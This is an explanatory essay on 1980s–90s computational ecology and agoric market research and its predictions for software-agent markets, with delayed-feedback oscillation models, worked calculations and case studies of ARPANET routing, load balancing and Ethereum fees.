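# What the computational ecology and agoric systems era predicted about agent markets

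## What were computational ecologies and agoric systems?

A computational ecology is a large set of programs that compete for shared resources, such as processor time or memory, using local, delayed and imperfect information, with no central controller. An agoric system (from *agora*, Greek for a meeting and market place) is a software system in which programs own such resources and trade them, along with services, at prices. Both ideas took shape in the 1980s, when offices and laboratories were linking their computers into networks. Much of the early work came from the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center (Xerox PARC) in California. The practical problem was how to schedule work across a network. One program could track everything on a single computer and decide what ran when, but nobody could see how to make that work across many machines with different owners.

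Bernardo Huberman, a physicist at Xerox PARC, distinguished closed systems from open ones by the information available in each. In a closed system, Huberman wrote in the magazine article *The Ecology of Computation*, a central scheduler with global knowledge of the system decides when each program runs. In an open system, each running program chooses its own resources, and its information about them may be late, incomplete or inconsistent. Huberman compared such programs to agents in a biological community, hence the term "ecology".

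### Bidding before prices

People used markets to share computers before these networks existed. In 1968 Ivan Sutherland described a paper-based auction for time on a PDP-1, an early computer that only one person could use at a time. Users received tokens according to their projects' priority and bid them for blocks of time. A higher bid displaced a lower one, and an outbid user could look for a cheaper block at a less popular hour. According to Ygge and Akkermans (2011), in *Decentralized Markets versus Central Control*, users learned to bid properly. However, they could not trade tokens or lower a bid, and Miller and Drexler (1988), in *Markets and Computation*, thought these rules made the scheme somewhat less flexible.

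People did the bidding in Sutherland's auction, whereas programs did it in *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980). A node (one processor in a network) with a task to assign becomes that task's manager and broadcasts an announcement. Idle nodes rank the announcements they receive and submit bids, and the manager awards the contract to the bidder that looks most suitable. The winner can split the task and assign the parts in the same way. In Smith's example, a simulated network of sensors that mapped vehicle traffic over a large area, a bid listed the bidder's position and the types of its sensors but no price. Smith doubted that a single number could rank tasks, because that would require all nodes to agree on what is important and importance to have only one dimension. A market price doesn't require such agreement, since buyers with different priorities can face the same price, but it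 is still a single number.

Malone, Fikes and Howard (1983), in *Enterprise*, applied much the same sequence to a network of personal workstations. A machine with a job to run broadcasts the job's description, estimated processing time and numerical priority. Idle machines reply with their estimated finishing times, and the job usually goes to the machine with the earliest time. *Spawn* (Waldspurger, Hogg and colleagues, 1992) reports that in Malone's simulations, pooling jobs this way performed significantly better than running each job on its home machine, over a wide range of settings.

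Miller and Drexler used a small example to show what Enterprise lost by having no prices. Suppose two machines are available, and the faster one has extra hardware for numerical work. A high-priority theorem-proving program would benefit slightly from the faster machine, while a lower-priority simulation of fluid flow needs it badly. Enterprise gives the faster machine to the theorem prover because it has higher priority. With prices, the simulation would offer almost nothing for the slower machine, so that machine would become cheap and the theorem prover would take it as a bargain.

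Miller and Drexler also disagreed with Malone about trust. Malone argued that programs, unlike people, can be built never to take advantage of one another. They replied that this works only when a single person or team writes all the programs. On an open network, many people write the programs, and those people have motives to take advantage of one another even if their programs have none.

### Hayek's argument, applied to programs

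The case for prices came from the economist Friedrich Hayek. He argued from 1937 onwards that the knowledge needed to run an economy is always scattered among people who each know their own circumstances, and that much of it is out of date by the time a planner could collect it. Prices provide some of the coordination that a planner would. In Hayek's best-known example, from 1945, a source of tin is lost, the price of tin rises, and tin users all over the world use less without needing to know why.

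Mark Miller, a computer scientist, and Eric Drexler, better known for writing about nanotechnology, had been working on computational markets since 1983. They thought programmers had already rediscovered half of Hayek's argument. Early programs resembled centrally planned households, and as they grew, one part would change data that another part relied on. Object-oriented programming dealt with this through encapsulation, in which each object (a self-contained piece of software) keeps its data private and other objects can only send it messages. Miller and Drexler replaced "individual" with "object" in a sentence where Hayek had defended giving each person a protected sphere of decision, and the result was a fair description of encapsulation. They concluded that computer science had "reinvented the notion of property rights".

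But encapsulation gave programs ownership only of information. Processor time and memory were still held in common. Miller and Drexler's example was the round-robin scheduler, which gives every running process an equal turn. If two programs run one process each, each gets half of the machine. If one of them then starts eight more processes, the other's share falls to a tenth. Miller and Drexler proposed extending encapsulation to resources, so that a program owns its slice of processor time or block of memory and gives it up only by consent, normally for payment. Each program can then guide itself using only local information. If it sells its output for more than its inputs cost, it is adding value, as measured by the rest of the system.

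Miller and Drexler expected software objects to group into computational "firms" that use instructions inside and prices outside, giving "islands of central direction in a sea of trade". Their reason was the one Ronald Coase gave in 1937 for why firms exist, which is that every market transaction has costs of its own, such as finding a partner and negotiating terms. In software, when the exchange and the objects are small enough, the bookkeeping uses more resources than better allocation could save. Where a single person owns both the machine and the programs, the currency just circulates. Circulating it takes some computing time but, they hoped, yields information useful for coordination.

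### The basic market terms

In *A Market-Oriented Programming Environment and its Application to Distributed Multicommodity Flow Problems*, Wellman (1993) defines an agent as a module that acts according to its own knowledge and interests. A price is what a buyer gives up for one unit of a good.

Programs A, B and C each need ten minutes of processor time, which is worth 9 credits to A, 7 to B and 4 to C. If only one workstation is idle, its owner can hold a second-price auction, in which bids are sealed and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If all three programs bid what the time is worth to them, A wins and pays 7. Bidding honestly is sensible because a program's bid determines whether it wins but not what it pays. If A had bid 6 to try to save credits, it would have lost time worth 9 that it could have bought for 7. If B had bid 10, it would have won and paid 9 for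 time worth 7.

Now suppose three workstations are idle, and their owners will accept no less than 3, 5 and 8 credits respectively. In a double auction, buyers post bids and sellers post asking prices, and a trade occurs when a bid meets an asking price. At a price of 6, two buyers (A and B) and two sellers are willing to trade. This is an equilibrium price, meaning that the quantity on offer equals the quantity buyers want, and any price between 5 and 7 would do as well. The time sold is worth 16 credits to its buyers and 8 to its sellers, so the trades produce a gain of 8, and no other set of trades yields more. No trader has to know what the time is worth to anyone else.

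Miller and Drexler relied on this last point when they considered whether programs were clever enough to trade. In laboratory double auctions, people who could only bid and accept, and who didn't know the other traders' preferences, still converged quickly on the prices that economic theory recommends. Spencer Star had obtained comparable efficiency with simple programs. This evidence was encouraging but limited, since it came from small markets in a single kind of good.

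### Physicists and designers

Work by most of these people appeared together in *The Ecology of Computation*, a collection edited by Huberman (1988). It mixed ecology, game theory, evolutionary biology and market mechanisms, and it contained two rather different research programmes.

Huberman and Tad Hogg, also a physicist at Xerox PARC, studied a network of programs much as a physicist studies a gas, focusing on the behavior of the whole population rather than the details of any single program. They asked when the population would settle down, oscillate, or become chaotic. *Distributed Computation as an Economic System* (Huberman and Hogg, 1995) later presented the comparison with market economies to economists.

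Miller and Drexler asked, as designers, which rules would make such a system work. Of their three chapters, *Markets and Computation* gives the general argument. Drexler and Miller's *Incentive Engineering* (1988) describes auctions for processor time and a market in storage, where objects pay rent for the memory they occupy and the system evicts those that cannot pay. Miller and Drexler's *Comparative Ecology* (1988) compares markets with biological ecosystems and with EURISKO, an AI program that revised its own rules of thumb, as ways of evolving software more competent than anything people could design directly. The software company Agoric, where Miller later became chief scientist, still presents the three papers as foundational.

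The two programmes came together in Spawn, a working market for idle workstation time that members of the Xerox PARC group built around 1990. They thought it worked, but wrote that few quantitative results existed to confirm or deny that economic methods suited computers, and they gave specific reasons for doubt. People differ enormously in their opinions and in how they decide, which may help keep human economies stable, whereas the programs on a network might be much more alike. Programs also decide orders of magnitude faster than people, and Huberman and Hogg's work suggested that the speed of decisions strongly affects whether a system oscillates or settles.

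### Market-oriented programming and the 1990s

At George Mason University in Virginia, the economist Don Lavoie and his colleagues Howard Baetjer and Bill Tulloh ran an agorics project that brought Miller and Drexler's ideas back to economics, Hayek's own discipline. They were interested in real markets where programmers would sell software components to one another, which they called "market-oriented programming" in 1991. Michael Wellman of the University of Michigan gave the phrase its lasting meaning.

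Wellman solved allocation problems by inventing an economy and computing its equilibrium. The programmer decides which goods exist, which agents produce or consume them and how the agents bid, and then runs the market. If every agent takes prices as given, then at equilibrium no agent can do better without another doing worse. Economists use market theory to explain how people behave, but Wellman used it only to design systems, so it did not matter whether people really behave that way. A designer who controls all the agents can program them to take prices as given. Agents with different owners may not do so, and Miller and Drexler had challenged Malone on this point.

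The hard part is finding the equilibrium when there are many goods. The nineteenth-century economist Léon Walras had imagined an auctioneer who calls out prices, hears how much everyone would buy and sell at them, and adjusts:

new price = old price + α × (total demand − total supply)

Here α is a small positive number that sets the size of each step. Wellman's system, WALRAS, ran a separate auction for each good. Agents sent each auction a demand curve (how much they would buy or sell at every possible price), assuming all other prices stayed fixed. The auction found the price at which supply met demand and posted it. Agents then revised any other bids that depended on that price, and the process repeated until no bids needed revising.

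Prices may never settle. Wellman showed that they do if goods are gross substitutes, meaning that a rise in the price of one good never reduces demand for another. Many computing resources are not gross substitutes. A program that needs memory and processor time together will buy less of both when the price of memory rises. The processor auction then lowers its price, which raises demand for memory again, and the cycle can repeat. Such markets can still settle, but Wellman's result does not guarantee it.

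By the mid-1990s there were enough applications to fill a book, *Market-Based Control* (1996), edited by Scott Clearwater of Xerox PARC. The publisher's synopsis, as reproduced by the bookseller Blackwell's, recommends the approach for systems that are otherwise very difficult to control, maintain or expand. A workshop report from the late 1990s, *Market-Oriented Approaches to Multiagent Systems*, classified the designs by whether they used an intermediary between traders. Traders deal directly with each other in the Contract Net and Enterprise. Wellman's markets use an auctioneer, which makes the rules easier to enforce but is less decentralised.

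Jeffrey Kephart, who co-wrote the Spawn paper, had meanwhile moved to IBM, where the Information Economies group turned from sharing computers to online commerce. *Dynamic pricing by software agents* (Kephart, Hanson and Greenwald, 2000) predicted that billions of software agents would be buying and selling information goods and services within about a decade. Some would be shopbots, which compare sellers' prices for a buyer, and others would be pricebots, which set and revise a seller's prices automatically. Nearly all would charge for their services, since banner advertising, then the usual way to fund a website, would not support them unless agents learned to read advertisements. The paper repeated the Spawn paper's caution in stronger terms, warning that it would be dangerous to assume that centuries of experience with human traders applies to this "new species of economic agent".

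### The predictions and how to test them

Something like those agents now exists, though later than predicted. A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model to choose and carry out actions for a user or firm. *Agentic markets* (Bichler, 2026) describes such agents searching, comparing, negotiating and buying on loosely worded instructions, whereas earlier agents mostly followed fixed rules. Many of them now act for different owners in the same markets, so the questions of the 1980s about stability, incentives and trust apply again, now to agents whose behaviour can depend on the model and the wording of a prompt.

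From here on, a prediction "held up" if the effect occurred, under the stated conditions, for the stated reason. A case from the period shows why the reason matters. In 1994 and 1995 Huberman and Clearwater reported that a market in which offices traded cold air controlled a building's temperature better than conventional equipment did. Ygge and Akkermans reproduced the result in a simulated building with 100 offices, where the market beat controllers that each managed one office independently. But they traced its success to information about the whole building, which the agents had before the auction started. When they gave a conventional controller the same kind of information, it did much better than the market. They then designed a different market, based on equilibrium prices, that matched this controller using only local information. So the effect Huberman and Clearwater reported was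 real but their explanation was mostly wrong, even though a better market could do what advocates of the approach had hoped.

The table lists the era's main predictions, with the evidence that would bear each one out.

| Prediction | Stated conditions and reason | What would bear it out |
|---|---|---|
| Oscillation under delay (Waldspurger and colleagues) | Many fast agents choose among shared resources on old information | Repeated swings in use or price that shrink when the delay does |
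| Stability through diversity (Waldspurger and colleagues) | Agents that decide differently do not all move at once | Mixed populations stay steadier than uniform ones under the same delay |
| Fragility of coupled markets (Wellman) | Separate auctions sell goods that buyers need together | Linked markets fail to settle where each alone would |
| Price wars (Kephart and colleagues) | Buyers use shopbots, and pricebots look only at immediate profit | Sellers undercut one another until it no longer pays, then prices jump back up |
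| Auctions for machine resources (*Incentive Engineering*) | Systems become too large and varied for central scheduling | Operators auction processor time and storage because central scheduling cannot cope |
| Adequate trading by simple agents (*Markets and Computation*) | The rules of a double auction make up for what traders lack | Simple programs reach near-equilibrium prices and most of the possible gains |
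| Charge-per-use with secure property (*Markets and Computation*) | Secure encapsulation prevents theft of code and data | Authors earn money each time a component runs, and the security makes this possible |
| Intelligence from trade (*Comparative Ecology*) | Competition in a market selects better programs than people can design | A market of programs gains abilities that nobody designed, and trade is the cause |

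Some of the predictions are easier to check than others. Kephart and colleagues specified their market down to the share of buyers who compare prices, and they gave a rough date. Miller and Drexler gave no dates, and a section of *Markets and Computation* argues that agoric systems could be a good idea even though none existed in 1988. The continued absence of such systems would therefore not refute Miller and Drexler by itself, but their reasons, mainly that computers were becoming "too complex for central planning", can be compared with how computer networks later developed.

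## Why did theory predict that software agents would oscillate?

Suppose a network has two identical machines and many programs, each of which moves to whichever machine is reported to be less busy. If the reports are current, the programs spread out evenly. If the reports are a minute old, programs keep moving to the quieter machine for a minute after it has filled up. When the reports finally show the crowding, the programs leave for the other machine and overshoot again. Ecologists had known since the 1940s that delayed feedback can make animal populations rise and fall in this way. In the 1988 collection *The Ecology of Computation*, Huberman and Hogg gave an equation for populations of programs that can be used to calculate how old the information has to be before the swings begin.

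### The model

In the simplest version, every agent uses one of two resources. A fraction f use resource 1, and the other 1 − f use resource 2. Each agent reconsiders its choice at random moments, on average α times per unit of time. The resources' payoffs, G1 and G2, depend on how many agents use each one. A resource's payoff usually falls as more agents use it, but it can also rise, for instance if programs on the same machine can reuse each other's results.

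Agents don't perceive these payoffs exactly. Youssefmir and Huberman, in *Clustered Volatility in Multiagent Dynamics*, treat each perceived payoff as the true payoff plus a random error, which follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. An agent picks resource 1 if its perceived payoff is the higher one. The difference between two such payoffs has a standard deviation of √2 × σ, so the probability of picking resource 1 works out as

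ρ(f) = ½ × [1 + erf((G1(f) − G2(1 − f)) / 2σ)]

Here erf is the error function, which rises smoothly from −1 to 1 and equals 0 when its input is 0. If the two resources have equal payoffs, ρ is one half. If resource 1's payoff is higher by several times σ, nearly every agent that reconsiders will pick it.

In a short time dt, a fraction α dt of the agents reconsider. Before they do, a share f of them use resource 1, and afterwards a share ρ do. The population therefore changes at the rate

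df/dt = −α(f − ρ(f))

Now add an information delay τ, the time between a change in a resource's state and the moment agents act on news of it. Agents compare the payoffs as they were τ ago, so the equation becomes

df/dt = −α[f(t) − ρ(f(t − τ))]

Only the choice depends on old information. The first f counts the agents who are actually using resource 1 and might leave it, so it stays current.

### A worked example

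Youssefmir and Huberman use these payoffs:

G1 = 4 + 7f − 5.333f²
G2 = 7 − 3 × (share on resource 2)

with α = 1 and σ = 0.25. Resource 2 only gets worse with crowding. Resource 1 improves with company until about two-thirds of the agents use it, and then it gets worse too. Since the share on resource 2 is 1 − f, its payoff is 4 + 3f, and the gap between the two is

G1 − G2 = 4f − 5.333f²

The gap is zero at f = 0.75, where every agent earns 6.25. It is also zero when nobody uses resource 1, but once a few agents do, that resource becomes the better one and attracts more. The average payoff also peaks at f = 0.75, so with perfect and current information, selfish agents would reach the best split without coordination.

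Perception error moves the resting point, where f = ρ(f), from 0.75 to about 0.70. At 0.75 the payoffs are equal, so the agents that reconsider split evenly and resource 1 loses users. The loss stops at about 0.70 because resource 1's payoff is then 6.29 and resource 2's is 6.10, a difference just large enough for 70% of the deciding agents to pick resource 1.

Stability depends on how strongly agents react near this point. The gap's slope there is 4 − 10.667 × 0.70, or about −3.47. The bell curve multiplies this by 0.98, which gives ρ a slope of −3.41. So if resource 1 appears to have one percentage point too many users, the share of deciding agents who pick it drops by 3.4 points.

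### How much delay the agents can tolerate

Let x be a small departure of f from its resting value, and let s = 3.41 be the size of the slope. For small departures the equation simplifies to

dx/dt = −αx(t) − αs × x(t − τ)

Both terms normally push x back towards zero. But the second term, which is larger, depends on the value x had a time τ earlier. If x has changed sign since then, this term pushes it further from zero.

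At the boundary between swings that die out and swings that grow, x repeats itself steadily with some angular frequency ω. Substituting x = e^(iωt) and separating the real and imaginary parts gives two conditions:

cos(ωτ) = −1/s
sin(ωτ) = ω/(αs)

The squares of a sine and a cosine sum to 1, so ω = α√(s² − 1). The critical delay is therefore

τ = arccos(−1/s) / (α√(s² − 1))

With s = 3.41 and α = 1, this is 1.868 / 3.261, or about 0.57. The agents start to oscillate once their information is older than 0.57 times the mean time between decisions. If each agent reconsiders once a minute on average, the limit is about 34 seconds.

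The same formula appeared almost thirty years later in research on queues. Pender, Rand and Wesson (2016), in *Managing Information in Queues*, studied customers who choose between two queues using old reports of the queues' lengths. One of their examples was a Florida hospital whose website, at 4:04 pm, showed an emergency-room waiting time from 3:44. Their critical delay matches Huberman and Hogg's if α is replaced by the rate at which customers finish service. For one set of values, the critical delay was about 0.36, and in numerical solutions the queues evened out at a delay of 0.34 and oscillated at 0.4. They also proved that if the balanced state is unstable at one fixed delay, it is unstable at every longer one.

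Agents oscillate only if they overreact to differences in load as well as acting on old information. If s is 1 or less, the formula has no solution and the population settles at any delay. Since α and τ enter as a product, the speed of decisions matters only relative to the delay. Programs that decide a thousand times faster than people need information a thousand times fresher to stay equally stable, which is why the speed of software worried the Spawn group. At the threshold, a full cycle takes between two and four times the delay for any s above 1, and about 3.4 times the delay in the example.

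### Why accurate agents are less stable

Agents with a smaller error σ react more sharply to a given difference in payoffs. The table shows the equations' results for the same two resources when only σ changes.

| Error σ | Share on resource 1 at rest | Slope of ρ | Critical delay (in mean times between decisions) | Average payoff at rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.72 | −7.0 | 0.25 | 6.24 |
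| 0.25 | 0.70 | −3.4 | 0.57 | 6.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | −1.6 | 1.8 | 6.20 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.7 | none (always stable) | 6.13 |

Halving the error from 0.25 to 0.125 adds only about 0.01 to the payoff when the system is at rest, but it more than halves the delay the agents can tolerate. Once the error exceeds about 0.75, the instability disappears, though the payoff is slightly lower. A designer who improves every agent's measurements could therefore make the system perform worse.

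Metzler, Klein and Bar-Yam (2003), in *Efficiency through disinformation*, worked out the extreme case, in which clients make no errors and always send a request to whichever of two servers had the shorter queue a fixed time ago. The load oscillates however short this delay, although a shorter delay makes the swings smaller. Each full cycle takes exactly four times the delay. With a delay of five processing times, the difference in queue length swings by 10 requests in each direction, and a simulation with 100 clients agreed well with this prediction.

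Metzler and colleagues then let the servers give clients the wrong answer with probability p. This shrinks the swings to 1 − 2p times their original size, but it also adds random fluctuations and makes the clients less able to compensate for changes. For example, if a fifth of the clients insist on using one server, the others can even out the load only if fewer than about 38% of answers are wrong.

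Their calculation also shows that oscillation doesn't always reduce output. As long as neither queue runs empty, both servers stay busy and together finish as many requests as they would without oscillation. Output falls when the swings are so large that one server sits idle while requests wait at the other. With 10 clients and a delay of ten processing times, total output falls by a quarter. So agents that oscillate won't necessarily waste resources, because waste also depends on how much work is waiting.

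### What the simulations confirmed

Huberman and Hogg's equation describes the average behaviour of a very large population. In *Dynamics of Computational Ecosystems* (1989), Kephart, Hogg and Huberman tested it by simulating agents individually. *Learning in Multi-level Stochastic games with Delayed Information* (2013) cites that work as showing that the simulation and the equation agree. With enough delay, the simulated agents oscillated without settling, and in some cases their behaviour became chaotic. In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting state grow until long-range prediction is impossible, even when the rules contain no randomness.

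The worked example also becomes chaotic. When Youssefmir and Huberman solved the equations with almost all agents using information five decision times old, nearly nine times the critical delay, f rose and fell with no regular pattern. Purely competitive agents with one shared delay can oscillate, but their average behaviour can't be chaotic. John Mallet-Paret and George Sell proved in 1996 that an equation of this type, with a single delay, cannot become chaotic if more crowding always makes agents less likely to choose the resource. The theorem doesn't rule out chaos in the example, because there more users make resource 1 more attractive relative to resource 2 until f reaches 0.375, and only then less attractive.

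### Long-lived poor states

The 1989 simulations also confirmed a prediction that does not depend on delay. In *Persistence of Nonoptimal Strategies* (1989), Ceccatto and Huberman considered resources that get better as more agents use them. The population can then have two stable resting points with an unstable one in between. For example, if programs gain a lot from sharing a machine with other programs, all of them may stay on a slow machine when a faster one is free, because any program that moved alone would do worse.

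Huberman and Glance, in *Beliefs and Cooperation*, set out the mathematics. They define a function

Ω(f) = ∫₀^f [f′ − ρ(f′)] df′

whose graph has a valley at each stable resting point. With n agents and no delay, the long-run probability of finding the population at f is proportional to e^(−nΩ(f)), so it spends most of its time in the deepest valley. A population that starts in a shallower valley can leave only if enough agents happen to make mistakes at once. The average wait is proportional to e^(nh/σ), where h is the height of the barrier between the valleys, so it grows exponentially with the number of agents. The switch itself takes a time that grows only with the logarithm of n. An observer would see nothing happen for a very long time and then see almost everyone change at once.

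In Huberman and Glance's simulations, agents chose whether to contribute to a common good or free-ride on others. Two cooperating groups of six merged into a group of twelve. The larger group's most stable state was universal free-riding, but in one run everyone kept cooperating for almost 4,000 time steps before cooperation suddenly collapsed. In that run, 7% of actions had the opposite of their intended effect. At 9%, cooperation collapsed after hundreds of steps instead of thousands.

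This example also shows that the term "nonoptimal" can be misleading. Every member earned more while the group cooperated than after cooperation collapsed, so the "nonoptimal" state was better for them. The theory predicts that large populations get stuck, and whether they get stuck in a good or bad state depends on the payoffs and on where they started.

### Agents that predict

An obvious objection to the oscillation result is that competent agents would allow for the delay by estimating what has happened since their information was current. Kephart, Hogg and Huberman studied this in *Collective Behavior of Predictive Agents* (1990) and found that prediction improved performance when agents estimated the current state well enough. They compared two prediction methods, each with a characteristic weakness.

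"Technical analysts", a term from stock trading, extrapolate from the system's past behaviour but cannot account for how their own reactions will change it. In the linear equation, suppose every agent extends the latest trend it can see in a straight line to the present, so that it acts on f(t − τ) plus τ times the rate of change at t − τ. This is often a sensible correction for a single agent among many. If all the agents in the worked example do it, though, the critical delay falls from 0.57 to 0.28, because each one reacts to a trend that the others' reactions are creating.

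"System analysts" have a model of how the other agents decide and use it to calculate what those agents are doing now. In the 1990 study, they did extremely well when their information about the others was very accurate, but could do very badly when it was even slightly wrong. Kephart, Hogg and Huberman got good results from a hybrid that kept correcting its model of the other agents to fit their observed behaviour.

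So prediction can remove the instability only if agents are right about one another, including about how the others predict. General reasoning ability doesn't guarantee this. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) tested language-model agents on a version of the El Farol problem, in which each of N agents decides independently whether to go to a bar that holds only C. The agents could reason at length about what the others might do, yet they coordinated no better than people or simple baseline programs. This is evidence against assuming that agents will cancel out the delay just because they can reason about it, although the experiment does not test the delay equation itself.

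### Which results depend on which assumptions

The equation assumes many agents, each too small to matter alone. With few agents, chance makes their behavior depart from the equation. Huberman and Glance simulated groups of only ten. With little error and a delay of one decision time, large swings appeared, but they were less regular than the equation predicts, and the match improved in bigger groups. In the two-server model of Metzler and colleagues, the number of clients doesn't affect the size of the swings as long as both servers stay busy. The prediction of oscillation therefore holds in fairly small groups, but the exact threshold and period are reliable only in large ones. The number of agents matters more for the long-lived states, because the wait before the system leaves one grows exponentially with that number and may be short in a small group.

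Experiments with language models have mostly used few agents. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026), seven small models (124 million to 410 million parameters) repeatedly competed for a resource that could serve one to six of them. When the resource was abundant, overload fell to nearly zero. Because each agent was a seventh of the population and all seven decided at every time step, the results cannot confirm or refute a threshold for large populations whose agents decide at random moments.

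Timing matters more than the number of agents. In the model, agents decide at random moments and at a fixed average rate, so the population changes gradually. If everyone decides at once, in rounds, the equation becomes

f(next round) = ρ(f(this round))

and the resting point is unstable whenever s is greater than 1. The agents in the worked example would then oscillate even with information that was perfectly fresh at the start of each round. A variable rate can also help. If agents reconsider less often when their reports are old, and so keep ατ below 0.57, they remain stable. The conclusion that faster agents are less stable therefore assumes that they don't adjust their pace to the age of their information.

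The model also assumes that every agent's information is equally old. Pender and colleagues tested what happens when customers instead see the average queue length over a recent period, as patients do at many hospitals. With the same values that gave a critical delay of 0.36, the queues stayed balanced when the averaging period was 2 and oscillated when it was 4. Their formula puts the boundary at about 2.1, where the average age of the information is about three times the critical delay. Nasiff-Hadad, Yen and colleagues also got a stable response when they smoothed the information with a filter (*Collective Behavior of Distributed Systems in Manufacturing Environments*, 2004). Averaging weakens the response to any single moment, so the agents no longer all react to the same out-of-date snapshot.

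Differences between agents can also stabilize the system. Thomas and Sycara (1998), in *Heterogeneity, stability, and efficiency in distributed systems*, gave agents different switching costs, and under certain conditions the system became stable with nearly the best possible payoffs. Hogg and Huberman (1991), in *Controlling chaos in distributed systems*, restored stability by rewarding whichever agents did well, although Youssefmir and Huberman later found that occasional bursts of instability remained. The threshold of 0.57 therefore applies only to agents that have the same delay and decide in the same way.

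The restriction to two resources matters less. *Mean Field Queues with Delayed Information* (2021) derives an exact critical delay for any number of queues, and Nasiff-Hadad and colleagues extended Huberman and Hogg's model to many resources. The choice rule is not essential either. *Queues with Delayed Information* (2022) finds a critical delay for a broad family of rules, though the length of that delay depends on the rule.

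The basic model contains no prices, but adding them does not by itself remove the conditions for oscillation, because a price can be part of the payoff. If a seller raises its price as it gets busier, and buyers learn the price late, the equation keeps the same form. The price also makes buyers react more strongly to crowding, so a shorter delay is enough to cause oscillation. Prices help when they are current at the moment of purchase, as when a buyer has to accept the latest quote before the sale goes through. Spawn was a market, and Waldspurger and colleagues still described the agents in such systems as acting on delayed information. Linked markets can also fail to settle for the separate reason that Wellman identified.

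### What would count against the model

The clearest evidence against the model would be a large population of similar agents that react strongly to load and share a delay well above the critical value, yet stay steady. If swings remained the same size after an operator cut the delay, something else would be causing them. Near the threshold, a swing should take between two and four times the delay, so a daily cycle on a network whose load reports are five seconds old must have another cause, such as people's working hours.

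The theory predicts stability when agents react weakly or use information of widely varying age, so a steady system under those conditions is not evidence against it. Testing the theory therefore requires measuring s, the strength of the agents' reaction, as well as the delay. This is fairly easy with software agents, because an experimenter can give them different load reports and count how many choose each resource.

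## Did real networks and markets become unstable as predicted?

### Routing on the ARPANET

The best early case of programs oscillating because they acted on old information predates Huberman and Hogg's equation. It occurred in the ARPANET, the US research network that preceded the internet. With no central controller, each switching computer chose where to send every packet (a small block of data), always taking the route with the lowest total cost. Khanna and Zinky (1989), in *The Revised ARPANET Routing Metric*, explain how this worked and why engineers had to change it in July 1987.

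From 1979 switches chose routes by each link's measured delay, averaged over ten seconds. They sent each other updates when the average had changed enough, and at least every 50 seconds. This worked well in light traffic, because delay then depended mostly on the line itself, but in heavy traffic delay depended mostly on the queue. If two identical links connected two regions, nearly all the traffic would jump to whichever link had the shorter delay in the last update, because all the switches recalculated their routes at almost the same moment. The traffic would jump back after the next measurement, so half of the capacity between the regions would be idle at any given time.

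Khanna and Zinky used the ARPANET's layout and peak-hour traffic to calculate how strongly the network reacted. If a typical link had enough traffic to keep it 75% busy, its reported routing cost equaled that of four idle links, which drove away more than 90% of that traffic. Because all the switches decided at the same time, the network resembled the version of the two-resource model in which agents choose in rounds and overreaction alone can cause swings. Contrary to the simple equation, a link near its balanced load could stay there, and the large swings began only after something knocked it away.

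The engineers could not easily make the switches take turns, because packets carried only their destination and switches with conflicting routes could send them round in loops. Instead, they weakened the reaction so that costs could still swing, but only within limits. On a standard line, the reported cost now stayed constant until the link was half busy and never rose above three times its idle value. Each update could change it by only a little more than half the idle value. A link with the same 75% load now reported the cost of two idle links and lost less than 30% of its traffic.

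Between May and August 1987, the average round-trip delay at peak hours fell from 635 to 339 milliseconds, even though traffic rose by 13%. Part of the improvement came from traffic travelling between closer points in August, which made the shortest possible routes 18% shorter than in May. But the routes that packets actually took also moved closer to the shortest possible ones, and the number of packets lost to congestion dropped sharply, which steadier routing would explain. The ARPANET is therefore good evidence for the mechanism, but it isn't a successful forecast, because engineers had found and fixed the problem a year before *The Ecology of Computation* appeared.

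### Load balancers and stale reports

A load balancer is a program that assigns incoming tasks to servers. The obvious rule is to send each task to the server with the shortest queue, which works very well when the information about queues is current. In the late 1990s, the computer scientist Michael Mitzenmacher studied what happens when that information is old. In *How Useful is Old Information?*, he simulated 100 servers that post their queue lengths on a shared board every T units of time, where one unit is the average time needed to serve a task. The servers were busy 90% of the time on average.

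Even when T, the time between updates, was very small, sending tasks to the shortest posted queue was worse than choosing a server at random. Every task that arrived between two updates went to the same few servers, which soon had the longest queues while others emptied. Mitzenmacher called this herd behaviour and compared it to shoppers rushing to a newly opened checkout. This also happened with only eight servers.

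The remedy was to pick two servers at random and use the one with the shorter posted queue. This beat the other simple rules over a wide range of update intervals, though a purely random choice was better when the information was very old. The table uses Mitzenmacher's formula for the arrival rate to show why the remedy works. For 100 servers, some of which appear idle, it gives the approximate number of tasks that reach each apparently idle server in the time a server takes to finish one.

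| Rule | 1 server appears idle | 10 appear idle | 50 appear idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random server | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Better of two random servers | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Best of three random servers | 2.7 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Shortest posted queue | 90 | 9 | 1.8 |

Most tasks never sample the server that appears idle, so they cannot all go there. With a sample of two, no server receives more than twice the average flow, and with a sample of three, no more than three times. That is why the larger sample does better when the board is fresh and worse when it is old. In a blog post, the engineer Brooker (2012) found the same ordering in a simple simulation of ten servers. Choosing the best of all ten was the best policy with current data but became the worst as the data aged, and the best of two came to do better than the best of three.

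Mitzenmacher also tested a version in which each task used queue lengths from a different, randomly chosen time in the past. All the rules that relied on queue lengths did much better than when every task used lengths that were T units old, even though the average age was the same. Tasks that arrived together had different information, so they chose different queues, and some had nearly current information. A designer can therefore prevent herding without making the information fresher on average.

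Most of this evidence comes from simulations, but Mitzenmacher cites one working system. The builders of TranSend, a web service, saw "rapid oscillations in queue lengths" when their load reports arrived periodically. They solved the problem by having the balancer update its own count of a server's queue whenever it assigned a task, without waiting for the server's next report. *Balanced allocation* (2026) still treats out-of-date queue lengths as a normal condition in large production services. Here the instability occurred for the predicted reason, and the remedies add little enough overhead that a well-designed system can avoid it.

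### Ethereum's transaction fee

Routers and load balancers don't charge prices. Ethereum, a blockchain (a shared ledger that many computers maintain), does. It groups transactions into blocks, one about every 12 seconds, and measures the computing work in each block in units called gas. Since August 2021 a rule called EIP-1559 has set a base fee per unit of gas, which every user has to pay:

new fee = old fee × [1 + 0.125 × (gas used − target) / target]

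The target is half of a block's capacity, so a full block raises the fee by 12.5% and an empty one lowers it by 12.5%. Users see the current fee before they pay it, so the delay is on the seller's side, where each fee is set according to demand at the previous fee, one block earlier.

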